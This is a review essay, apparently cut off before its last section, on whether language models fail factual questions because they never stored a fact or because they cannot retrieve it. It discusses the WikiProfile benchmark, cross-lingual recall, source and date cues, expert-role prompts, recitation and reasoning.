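The usual test now, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), is to give a model 50 tokens of a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that longer prompts brought out more memorised text. In the same study, GPT-2, which had not been trained on the test documents, reproduced much less of them. Without such a comparison, one can't tell how much of a continuation any competent model could have predicted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that a longer prompt should bring out more text only if the model has memorised more, and that distinctive text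 from outside the training data should not appear however long the prompt is.

The added text also has to come from the original passage. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, measured the probability that three open models assigned to the next 32 tokens of 50,000 passages from a public collection of web text. The probability rose as they lengthened the original passage from 32 to 64 and 128 tokens. When they put another document before the passage, whether on a related topic or not, a continuation more often fell below their cutoff for memorisation than rose above it. The other document had less effect when the model had more of the original passage.

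A model is very unlikely to guess 50 tokens in a row, so reproducing them is good evidence that it has stored them. Answering a question about a document is a different task from continuing it, and the answer may be only a word or two, which a model could guess.

### The WikiProfile benchmark

Calderon and colleagues applied the method to single facts to test whether a model that answers a question incorrectly never stored the fact or stored it but can't retrieve it. The method is of little practical use for getting answers, because a person who has the article up to the missing name usually has the name too.

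WikiProfile is a benchmark built from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro doing most of the work. Gemini picked out names, dates, numbers and other possible answers that the preceding text pointed to without giving away. For example, its instructions reject "South Africa" as an answer when the sentence already places the airline Airlink in Johannesburg, because anyone could fill it in without knowing the airline. Gemini then wrote questions about 5,000 candidates and dropped any fact with at least one question that was ambiguous or had several right answers. The researchers checked the most doubtful facts by hand, which left 2,150.

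Each fact has ten questions, four of which are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions. The direct and reverse questions below use the fact about Love and Money.

| Task | What the model receives | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article's opening, up to the word "bassist" | Encoding |
| Contextual question | The same opening, then a question about who the bassist was | Encoding |
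| Direct question, in two wordings | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again? | Knowledge |
| Reverse question, in two wordings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three former members of Friends Again? | Knowledge |

The completion and the contextual question contain the left context, which is the source text up to the answer. The researchers included the contextual question because chatbots are trained to answer questions and may continue an unfinished sentence sensibly without giving the expected answer. The direct and reverse questions contain only what is needed to identify the answer.

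Thirteen models answered every question eight times with "thinking" off and eight times with it on. With thinking on, they generated a reasoning trace, text that works towards an answer, before the final answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded each response by comparing it with Wikipedia's answer. In a sample of 4,160 responses, a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with Gemini 98.2% of the time. A question's grade in each setting is the accuracy of its eight responses.

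A model passes a question if its grade is above 50%. It has encoded a fact if it passes either the completion or the contextual question with thinking switched off. Thinking is off because the model might otherwise work out the answer instead of reproducing it. The model knows a fact if it passes all four direct and reverse questions.

### What the models stored and what they recalled

The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts.

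| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

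Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. But without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models now make most of their factual errors because they can't retrieve what they have stored.

The high encoding rates apply to facts that the researchers chose because models had probably stored them. Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, and an article's first paragraph usually contains its best-known facts. The rates would probably be lower for facts from the middle of a long article or from a local newspaper. The rates also don't cover the newest models. The summary that Calderon and colleagues published in August 2026 reported on the same 13 models, none newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

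The left context seemed to matter most for obscure facts. The researchers compared facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. It could therefore produce about 15 percentage points more of the popular facts with the article's text than it recalled without it, and about 35 points more of the rare ones. An article may be a better cue for a fact that appears in few other places, which would explain this pattern. But a model also has more room to improve on facts it recalls badly, so helpful hints in the passage could produce the same pattern.

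Calderon and colleagues argue that the problem with rare facts is now mainly recall, since the gap in encoding between rare and popular facts is only five percentage points. Recall failures do account for most of the errors. But Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while it failed to recall them only 2.4 times as often. Encoding therefore still depends heavily on how well known a fact is, even though the model encoded almost every fact in the benchmark.

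Models also did worse when a question reversed the order in which the article stated a fact. GPT-5 answered direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and reverse questions about 74%. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, and were easier for nine of the 13. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean the models have stored the link between band and bassist in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

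Models could produce the multiple-choice result with a link in only one direction, from the band to the bassist. A model choosing between "Love and Money" and "Deacon Blue" is given the band's name, so it can check each option in the direction the article uses. The researchers also tested encoding only in the article's order, because a passage leading up to the reverse answer would often contain that answer. If a model had never stored a link from Paterson to the band, the benchmark would still classify its error as a recall failure.

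Thinking recovered many of the missing facts, especially rare ones and those in reverse questions. In the seven models designed to think before answering, it recovered 42 to 64% of the facts they had encoded but did not know without thinking. For facts they had not encoded, the recovery rate was 4 to 19%, calculated from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 5 to 20%, which is closer to the table than the 5 to 15% in a figure caption and the August summary. Some of these rates are based on very few facts. Gemini-3-Pro had failed to encode only about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them. The highest rate, 19% for GPT-5-mini, is based on about 360 facts.

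### One success for storage, four for knowledge

The benchmark's definitions widen the gap between encoding and knowledge. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly.

Suppose a model had an 85% chance of passing any question, with or without the article's text and regardless of how it did on the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 98% of the facts (1 − 0.15²) but all four knowledge questions for only 52% (0.85⁴). The benchmark would show a serious recall problem even though the text made no difference. In reality, a model that passes one question about a fact is much more likely to pass the others, so the definitions probably add far less than this to the measured recall problem, though they must add something.

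A better comparison in the benchmark is between the direct question and the contextual question, which is essentially the direct question with the article's text in front of it. The difference in accuracy between the two would show the effect of adding context, but Calderon and colleagues combine the results of these tasks and do not report accuracy for each one. Their figures for GPT-5 still put an upper limit on the difference. GPT-5 correctly answered direct questions on 82.9% of its encoded facts, which is about 79% of all the facts. It passed at least one of the two tasks with the article's text for 95.3% of the facts, so it can't have passed the contextual question more often than that. Adding the text to a direct question therefore raised GPT-5's success rate by at most about 16 percentage points.

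That is a large effect for a model that already answers most of the questions, but it is less than half of the 34-point gap between what GPT-5 had encoded and what it recalled directly. The rest of the gap comes from the reverse questions, which the paper never tested with the article's text.

The effect on direct questions may be modest because context adds little when the question already contains a good cue. The question about Love and Money gives the band's name, its members' previous group and the instrument played by the person it asks for. The article adds a city, a year and three names, which may help only when the question alone is not quite enough.

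### How much the passage gives away

Some of those 16 points may come from better guessing, since a passage like the one about Love and Money rules out some wrong answers. Calderon and colleagues required the left context to allow only one right answer, and they relied on Gemini to reject answers that were too easy to predict. Gemini's judgement may be a poor guide to what GPT-5 can guess.

The smallest model, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, produced 14.3% of the facts when it had the article's text. Without the text, thinking helped it recall hardly any of them. The benchmark counts nearly all of these as facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall, but the results would look the same if the model had guessed well from the passage.

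The stronger models were probably remembering most of the answers rather than guessing. The answers include dates and quantities, such as the 159.2 million iPhone 11s sold by March 2022, and the researchers balanced the candidates by answer type to keep a wide range. A model that could only guess would not reach 98% on them.

The results with thinking also suggest that "encoded" means more than "easy to guess from the passage". If it didn't, there would be no obvious reason for thinking to recover so many more of the encoded facts, because the model no longer had the passage when it answered. But the comparison is imperfect because the facts that a model failed to produce even with the article's text are likely to be the hardest in the benchmark, so thinking should help less with them whatever the reason for the failure. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning from related facts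 would also work better for encoded facts, though they consider recall the simpler explanation.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) gives separate evidence that models store facts they don't produce. It used reinforcement learning to make a model's occasional correct answers more likely, and the model began to reliably recall facts it had rarely got right. The method needs no source text, so hints in a passage can't explain the improvement. The method works only if the model already produces the right answer some of the time.

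Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested the guessing objection more directly, with a much smaller cue. They took 16 open models from older families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, gave them the first token of the right answer, and let them continue. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the models' errors on answers longer than one token. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share, 40 to 50% in all but the three weakest models.

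A first token reveals more about the answer than a passage does because it is part of the answer. Someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. To account for such guessing, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a place. They gave the model each question with the first token of its correct answer and, separately, with the first token of its partner's answer. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the right and wrong tokens about equal probability, and used only questions for which the right token was not among the model's leading candidates. If the token only narrowed the guesses, a model should continue from the right and wrong tokens with equal confidence.

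In this test, four models continued the right start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so they must have stored something about these answers. But with a preference this modest, they could still be guessing much of the time. The result also concerns first tokens, which may work differently from the opening of an article.

The wrong tokens also show how a cue can produce confabulation. Llama-3.1 8B changed its original answer to 74% of the questions when given the right token and 78% when given the wrong one. The wrong token almost never led to a correct answer, but it usually led to one of the right type, such as another city. Nearly all the questions where both tokens changed the answer were ones the model had originally got wrong, so a misleading cue spoiled few correct answers but often replaced one wrong answer with another plausible one.

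Sok and colleagues also looked for evidence that the models had stored the answers elicited by the first token. Without that cue, Llama-3.1 8B produced 77% of these answers in at least one of 16 attempts with reasoning, compared with 59% of the answers to all the questions it had got wrong. Sok and colleagues describe this as Calderon and colleagues' test of encoding, but that test uses the source text, rules out reasoning and requires most responses to be right. One success in 16 attempts is weaker evidence, because a model that tries many plausible names may find the right one by luck.

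The most useful missing control is a comparison with a model that could not have learned the answers, which researchers use when studying memorised text. Calderon and colleagues could give a model the openings of articles about events after its training ended. If GPT-5 completed a tenth of those correctly, guessing could explain a similar share of its successes with the article's text. A low rate would make the case for recall much stronger.

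### Why rewording seemed not to matter

Calderon and colleagues wrote each direct and reverse question in two ways. One stayed close to the article's wording ("three former members of Friends Again"), and the other was conversational ("the three guys from Friends Again"). They ran 104 statistical tests, covering every model with and without thinking, and found no reliable difference between the two wordings. This is surprising because Jang and colleagues found that wording had a strong effect in small models.

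Much of the difference probably arises because commercial models have been trained on many more forms of request. The two wordings in WikiProfile are also much more alike than the statements and list entries that Jang and colleagues compared. Both are complete questions, and they identify the answer in much the same way. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a commercial model would do worse with a short label such as "Love and Money, bassist:".

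The tests also compared the overall distribution of grades for each wording, which can hide changes in the results for individual facts. If a model passed 100 facts only in the article's wording and another 100 only in the conversational wording, the two distributions could be identical even though rewording changed the result for 200 facts. Under the benchmark's definition, the model would know none of the 200. So the tests show that neither wording is easier on average, but a model may still recall a particular fact in only one of them.

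### Wrong answers with and without the passage

WikiProfile can't show whether restoring the source text makes a model confabulate more. The grade for a question excludes abstentions and vague or partly right answers, so a model that abstains seven times and gives the right name once gets 100%.

Such responses made up less than 5% of the total, probably in part because the prompt told the models to respond only with the answer. This makes the benchmark close to the compulsory round in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment, so a change in a model's reporting threshold can hardly affect the score. When a model didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, so adding the article's text probably reduced the number of wrong answers.

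The result could be different for a model that is free to abstain, as most people would want it to be. Suppose the model declines to answer 20 questions without the article's text but answers all 20 with it. If 15 of the new answers are right, the text has added 15 correct answers and five errors. If only five are right, it has added mostly errors. WikiProfile's results are compatible with either outcome because the models had so little opportunity to abstain.

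Every question in the benchmark also has a true answer, so it doesn't test whether a model will invent one when none exists, such as a bassist for a band that never had one. The grades also don't separate ordinary mistakes from responses that cite information the prompt didn't contain. Calderon and colleagues print one such response as an example of a grading dispute. Gemini-2.5-Pro was asked, without any passage, which institution had received the fossil "Apex" on loan in December 2024. It replied that "according to the provided information" the loan dated from December 2022 and that it therefore couldn't answer, although the prompt had provided no such information.

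## Partial cues: naming the source, the language or the date

Someone who wants to know who played bass in the band Love and Money seldom has the text that precedes the bassist's name in the Wikipedia article. But they may know that Wikipedia has an article on the band, that the article is in English, or that the band formed in 1985. Each detail is a small part of the context in which a model probably learned the answer, and adding it to a question takes only a few words.

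Naming the source, language or date restores context only if that cue was present when the model learned the fact. To be useful, the cue must also produce more correct answers. To rule out extra confabulation, researchers have to count wrong answers separately from abstentions. Experiments on partial cues usually meet only one or two of these three conditions.

### Naming the source

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, borrowed a habit from journalists, who attribute what they report. They added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions, hoping that models would quote more text they had memorised from Wikipedia and therefore invent less. Their main measure was how much of the output matched Wikipedia word for word:

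overlap = 25-character sequences in the output that occur in Wikipedia ÷ all 25-character sequences in the output

Twenty-five characters is about five words. Complete Wikipedia articles scored 99.9%, and documents from a general text collection scored 17%.

Weller and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a short answer followed by an explanation, and measured the overlap in the explanation. The table gives some of their results for two sets of general-knowledge questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

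| Added to the question | Overlap, Natural Questions | Correct, Natural Questions | Correct, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 32.9% | 77.8% |
| "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 34.3% | 34.8% | 78.8% |
| A request to use only what one can attribute to Wikipedia | 37.0% | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| A statement that a direct quote from Wikipedia follows | 33.8% | 27.6% | 70.1% |
| A request to use information from Reddit | 26.5% | 31.6% | 75.8% |

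The prompts changed the wording more reliably than the number of correct answers. The request that raised overlap most produced one more correct answer per hundred on Natural Questions and one fewer on TriviaQA. Announcing a direct quote slightly raised overlap on Natural Questions but reduced correct answers by about five per hundred. Strict scoring may explain some of that drop, since a quotation is less likely than a bare name to match the reference exactly. The quoting also came too late to help, because the model gave its answer before the explanation.

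Weller and colleagues checked for false statements by reading 50 responses at each of four levels of overlap. They found invented or incorrect information in 20% of responses with less than a quarter overlap, 22% of those between a quarter and half, 12% of those between half and three quarters, and 6% of those above three quarters. Responses that quote more seem to be more reliable, but this may be because a model quotes more when it knows the subject well. The best prompt raised average overlap from 33% to 37%, which is still in the range where 22% of responses contained false information. The researchers did not report whether the prompts changed the rate of false statements, and they did not count abstentions.

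The phrase "according to Wikipedia" also probably didn't accompany Wikipedia's articles when models learned them. The articles were in the training data, but they rarely contain the phrase, which is more typical of other people's writing about what Wikipedia says. The prompt seems to work mainly as an instruction. It made little difference to T5, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but roughly doubled the overlap in FLAN-T5, a version trained to do so.

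Naming a source can lead a model to make false statements in that source's style. Suppose a user asks about the lighthouse at Port Ellery, a town invented for this example, and the model has stored only that the lighthouse exists. It might reply that it doesn't know the lighthouse's age. If the user adds "according to Wikipedia", it might instead write: "Port Ellery Lighthouse is an active lighthouse on the north coast. It dates from 1874 and stands 31 metres tall." Encyclopedia articles about lighthouses usually give a date and a height, so a model imitating one may make up both. Phrases such as "is an active lighthouse on the" occur in articles about real lighthouses, so the overlap score could rise even though both numbers are confabulations.

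Weller and colleagues saw something similar in a real test when they asked a small model to complete Smokey Bear's slogan, "Only you can prevent forest fires". It answered "Only you can see me". With the Wikipedia prompt it gave another wrong answer, "Only you can remember", but its explanation overlapped more with Wikipedia. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) used the same overlap score to train a model to prefer whichever of two responses of similar length overlapped more with its source texts, which would also reward the lighthouse answer.

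### Web addresses in training

A source name is a better test of context reinstatement if it accompanied the text during training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name above each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it.

In their main result, which concerns learning, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with addresses averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of text without them. The model trained without addresses needed 50% more text to catch up. Neither model saw an address during the tests, so the gain does not come from restoring a cue.

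The researchers then added addresses to the test questions too, inventing a suitable one for each test, such as the address of a nonexistent fact-quiz site. The score of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the ordinary model's score rose from 55.7% to 55.8%. The encoding specificity principle predicts this pattern, because only the first model had learned with such cues. But its gain was only half a percentage point, and the researchers trained each model just once.

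Addresses made more difference when the prompt contained no worked examples. The next table gives results for the model trained with addresses, using two real sites: 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, and Fact Monster, a trivia site.

| Address before the question | Everyday common sense | Elementary science facts | Easy school science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 69.6% |
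| 4chan | 53.6% | 47.8% | 66.7% |
| Fact Monster | 60.9% | 52.4% | 70.7% |

Each test used 1,000 questions, so a difference of one or two points could be due to chance, but the six-point gain in common sense is probably real. This gain doesn't show that the address brought back facts learned from Fact Monster, because the questions did not come from that site, and Gao and colleagues got a similar gain with their invented quiz site, which cannot have been in the training data. An address probably indicates what kind of text the model should produce, such as careful answers to quiz questions. The model chose among given answers in these tests, so it could not abstain, and the tests did not show whether the address would lead it to invent an answer.

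Gao and colleagues also found that a model can come to depend on such a cue. When they put an address above every document throughout training and then tested the model without one, it scored 28.8% on a harder science test, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model. Thomson and Tulving's students similarly did worse without the weak cues they had learned to rely on.

Later studies disagree about which labels are worth adding. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic or quality had no noticeable effect, although Gao and colleagues had reported that topic labels could work. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial text generated from known rules, and found that training with labels made models worse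 at inferring a text's hidden features from a short extract. This could matter for factual questions, which are short and usually have no label.

### The language of learning

The language of a document was certainly present as a cue when a model learned from it. This cue has a close parallel in human memory. In *Language-dependent recall of autobiographical memories*, Marian and Neisser (2000) asked Russian-English bilinguals to recall events from their lives in response to prompt words. Memories were more accessible when the interview was in the language spoken during the event.

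An earlier conference paper, Marian (1999), in *Language-Dependent Memory*, gives figures for two experiments with this design. Twenty students who had moved to the United States at about age 14 were interviewed partly in Russian and partly in English, with eight prompt words in each language. They believed the study was about storytelling.

| Language in use at the time of the event | Memories per student, Russian interview | Memories per student, English interview |
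|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5.15 | 2.85 |
| English | 1.30 | 3.35 |
| Both | 1.45 | 1.75 |
| Total | 7.90 | 7.95 |

The language of the interview strongly affected which memories came to mind but not how many, since almost every prompt word produced one story in either language. In the second experiment, Marian gave half the prompt words in the other language and found that the language of the word and the language of the interview both affected which memories came to mind. The experiments could not measure accuracy because nobody had a record of the events.

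*Language-Dependent Memory in Bilingualism*, a review by Fernandez-Duque, Standley and colleagues (2024), reports that language also affects recall of general knowledge. In one experiment, Mandarin-English bilinguals had to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance, which could be either the Statue of Liberty or a statue of Mao. Language influenced answers more when a question had several right answers than when it had only one, such as the capital of Illinois. In another experiment, students gave more correct answers about school subjects when they were tested in the language they had learned in, but only if they were about equally good at both languages. For someone who speaks a language poorly, the difficulty of using it can outweigh the benefit of the match.

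The standard test for models is *ECLeKTic*, a benchmark by Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025). They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages and had at least 100 views in a year. Gemini wrote a question from each article's opening, and people checked the questions and their translations. The benchmark has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. One suitable fact is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, because Meister had an article only in the German Wikipedia.

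The main score is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly both in the article's language and in the test language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 41.6%. The transfer score counts only questions that the model could answer in the article's language, and Gemini 2.0 Pro answered 65% of these correctly in the other languages. So even when the model had clearly stored a fact, it failed about a third of the time when asked in another language.

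The design assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia was also missing from the model's training text in that language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) controlled this directly by removing Persian text about the relevant people and things from a stage of training. In Persian, the model could recall few of the facts it had learned in English.

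Goldman and colleagues also tried adding hints for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Added to the question | Correct in both languages | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5% | 62.3% |
| Permission to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% | 64.4% |
| The name of the article's language | 41.4% | 70.0% |
| The language and the article's title | 47.4% | 75.8% |
| The article's opening, which contains the answer | 94.3% | 96.0% |

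Naming the language helped, although a general reminder did not. But the hint also narrows the possible answers. If a user says the relevant knowledge is in German, the model can favour German names. A title can reveal even more, and in the Brad Pitt example the title is the answer. Goldman and colleagues counted abstentions as wrong answers, so we can't tell from their scores whether the hints led to more invented names.

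Newer models have a smaller gap. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answered 64.6% of the questions correctly in the article's language and 58.6% in other languages. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 67.7% and 58.9%.

Much of the gap seems to come from names. When Piratla and colleagues restored the names in a translated question to their original spelling and script, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60 to 70% of their lost accuracy. This fits Goldman and colleagues' finding that facts transfer best between languages that share a script. A user who can't write Hindi may therefore get much of the benefit by copying in the Hindi name. But the original form isn't always necessary. Models answered a question about the Indian hill Pavagadh correctly in almost every language, even though its name appears on the web only in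 Hindi, English and Korean.

Piratla and colleagues also asked whether a model that fails in another language has no access to the fact or only has less confidence in it. When asked what year Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, began, the model gave wrong answers that clustered around the right one, 1992, whereas a model with no access might give any year. Across the benchmark, they averaged ten answers in each language and found that the averages were practically the same for about 90% of the questions. On this account, changing the language makes the model's answers more scattered. Each answer can still be a precise, plausible year that a reader would have no reason to doubt.

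A model can also supply the language cue itself. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to translate a question into another language, answer it in that language and translate the answer back. To check that the benefit didn't just come from extra reasoning, they also had models reason in the language of the question.

| How the model reached its answer | Facts from one language's Wikipedia | Facts in every language's Wikipedia |
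|---|---|---|
| Directly | 38.4% | 54.6% |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 44.6% | 62.1% |
| Through English | 47.6% | 66.2% |
| Through the article's own language | 51.0% | Not applicable |
| Through a language the model chose after considering the fact's origin | 53.1% | 70.4% |

The article's own language gave better results than English, as expected if language works as a retrieval cue. But letting the model choose the language improved on same-language reasoning by about as much for facts in every Wikipedia (8.3 points) as for facts in only one (8.5). Facts in every Wikipedia weren't learned in a single language that the model could return to. Some of them may still be much more common in one language, but part of the gain probably comes from thinking about where a person or place is from, or from using a language in which the model is stronger.

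Diskind and colleagues' scores don't show whether a change of language replaced a wrong answer or an abstention, and their examples include both. An Italian question asked where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz had studied. Through English the model wrongly named the University of Buenos Aires, and through Spanish it correctly named La Plata. A Japanese question asked which company had built the Preconsa district. Through English the model misread the name, found no information and abstained, but through Spanish it answered "Promotora de Construcciones, S.A. (PRECONSA)", which was graded correct. The reference answer contains only the short name, which is also the name of the district, so the grade doesn't show whether the model recalled the longer name or made it up.

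The language of the question seems to matter more than the language of the reply. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), Llama 3 models often replied in English to questions in Chinese or Korean, but they did better with the original question than with an English translation.

The language of a question can also affect which of two conflicting accounts a model gives. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave models two documents that disagreed about a fact, one in English and one in another language. The models tended to follow the document in the language of the question. This did not test recall, because the models were given the documents, but a model that has memorised conflicting accounts might do the same. If so, asking in the original language would elicit the local version of a fact, whether or not it was true.

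### The date

Adding a year to a question can restore context or change the question's meaning. "Who was the British prime minister in 2012?" has a different answer from the same question about 2022. If adding the year makes a model answer "David Cameron", the improvement can be explained by the clearer question, without assuming better access to memory. To show that a date restores context, an experiment would have to add the source document's year to a question whose answer never changes.

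When a prompt gives no date, the model has to assume one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines this assumption through verb tense, for instance by naming a recent event and measuring whether the model continues in the past or present tense.

Some researchers include the date in training, so the model at least encodes it. *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (2022) placed a sentence such as "Today is 18 January 2015" before a document to tell the model when the document was written. That wording was chosen because its summaries overlapped most with reference summaries, which is only weak evidence of factual accuracy.

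*Keeping in Time* (2023) added the year to short messages and trained a model to judge whether they were positive. For "I really do enjoy being single", written in 2018, the model gave a score of 0.510 with the correct year, 0.503 with 2013 and 0.495 with 2023. Scores above 0.5 counted as positive, so changing the year to 2023 reversed the classification. The correct year gave the best score, as context reinstatement would predict, but the differences are tiny, this is a single example, and the task doesn't involve recalling facts.

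*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to testing factual recall. It put dates before descriptions of events to test whether three small models connected the two. The most successful wording, "It is" followed by the day, month and year, reached only 12.3% accuracy, and putting the year first made the results worse. The date is part of the fact being tested, so the experiment can't show whether a date helps a model recall anything else.

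### Expert roles

Many users begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged users to assign roles such as "math teacher". Such a role doesn't describe the context in which the model learned the information. A physics textbook, for example, doesn't open by telling readers that they are world-class physicists, so the encoding specificity principle gives no reason to expect that telling the model this would improve its recall.

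In *Prompting Science Report 4*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) assigned roles to models and tested them on difficult academic questions. Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy, and an expert role in the wrong field sometimes reduced it. Roles with little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, often reduced it too. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* adds that the toddler role consistently reduced accuracy, while the effect of the layperson role varied between models.

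When a model does worse answering as a toddler, it still has the facts but is probably giving the kind of answer that suits a toddler. Weller and colleagues also tested a prompt that combined a role with a source, in which the model spoke as an expert Wikipedia editor who was confident in the answer. With this prompt, the model's correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 77.8% to 73.2%.

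## Context the model recalls for itself

A user can name a fact's source, language or date only if they know something about where the fact came from. A model can also supply context itself by writing out related facts before it answers. It predicts each word from the preceding text, including its own output, so a fact it has just written affects the answer in much the same way as a fact in the user's question.

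When a user asks who played bass in Love and Money, a model might first write that three former members of Friends Again helped form the band in Glasgow in 1985. This restores much of the passage that leads up to Bobby Paterson's name. But if the model writes that the band formed in Manchester, that error becomes a cue for some other band.

### Reciting a passage before answering

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares a model to a student asked for the tenth decimal of pi. The student has probably never read a sentence saying that it is 5, but can recite 3.1415926535 and read off the last digit. Similarly, a question rarely looks like the text from which a model learned the answer, and reciting a passage gives the model context that resembles that text.

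The prompt showed the model a few questions, each followed by a suitable passage. The model then wrote a passage for a new question and answered the question with that passage in its context. The researchers repeated this 20 times per question and took the most common answer. On Natural Questions, this method, called recitation, raised the share of correct answers from 25.8% to 28.7% for Google's PaLM and from 31.5% to 35.8% for OpenAI's Codex. Codex reached 49.3% when given a genuine passage containing the answer.

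Some of the gain may come from the voting, since the direct answers did not get 20 attempts. A fairer comparison used HotpotQA, whose questions each require two or more facts. PaLM got 23.7% right with a vote over 20 step-by-step explanations and 26.5% with a vote over 20 sets of recited passages.

The recited passage was often more than a cue, because it already contained the answer. This was true of 41% of the passages that UL2, another Google model, wrote for TriviaQA. UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time when its passage contained the answer and 21% of the time when it didn't. Reciting was therefore the hard part, and Sun and colleagues warned that a model that recites wrong facts will tend to answer wrongly.

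In another version, PaLM wrote a heading that identified a Wikipedia paragraph by article, section and position, then wrote the paragraph itself. This raised its score on Natural Questions from 28.7% to 32.2%. The heading resembles the source names that users add to prompts, but the gain can't be credited to the heading alone, because the researchers also trained PaLM further to connect questions, headings and paragraphs. They had to do this because section titles are usually missing from training text.

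### The same model with and without reasoning

Reasoning models now write such text without being asked to. In the WikiProfile benchmark, thinking recovered many facts that the models had stored but did not produce directly. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps with simple questions that don't require step-by-step reasoning. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which let users switch reasoning on or off. The weights are the same either way, so any difference in the answers must come from how the model uses what it has stored.

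The researchers asked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for things like the author of a book or someone's spouse. They collected up to 100 answers to each question in each mode and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being right, then

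pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that answers correctly 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of about 63%. Pass@100 is useful for testing whether a model can recall a fact at all.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the improvement often grew with *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of *k*. The researchers found no sign that complex questions benefited more than simple ones, which suggests that reasoning helped with recall rather than with breaking a problem into parts. But only about a tenth of the questions were complex, so the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

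Pass@k ignores wrong answers, so guessing can raise the score. A model that picked at random from 30 plausible years would hit the right one about 97% of the time in 100 attempts. Reasoning could therefore raise pass@k just by making a model's guesses more varied. But accuracy on a single attempt also rose, and the researchers chose the EntityQuestions topics because their answers are hard to guess, so more varied guesses can't explain the whole effect.

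### Meaningless filler

Reasoning may help simply by giving the model more computation. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer text before the answer allows more of it, whatever the text is about. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

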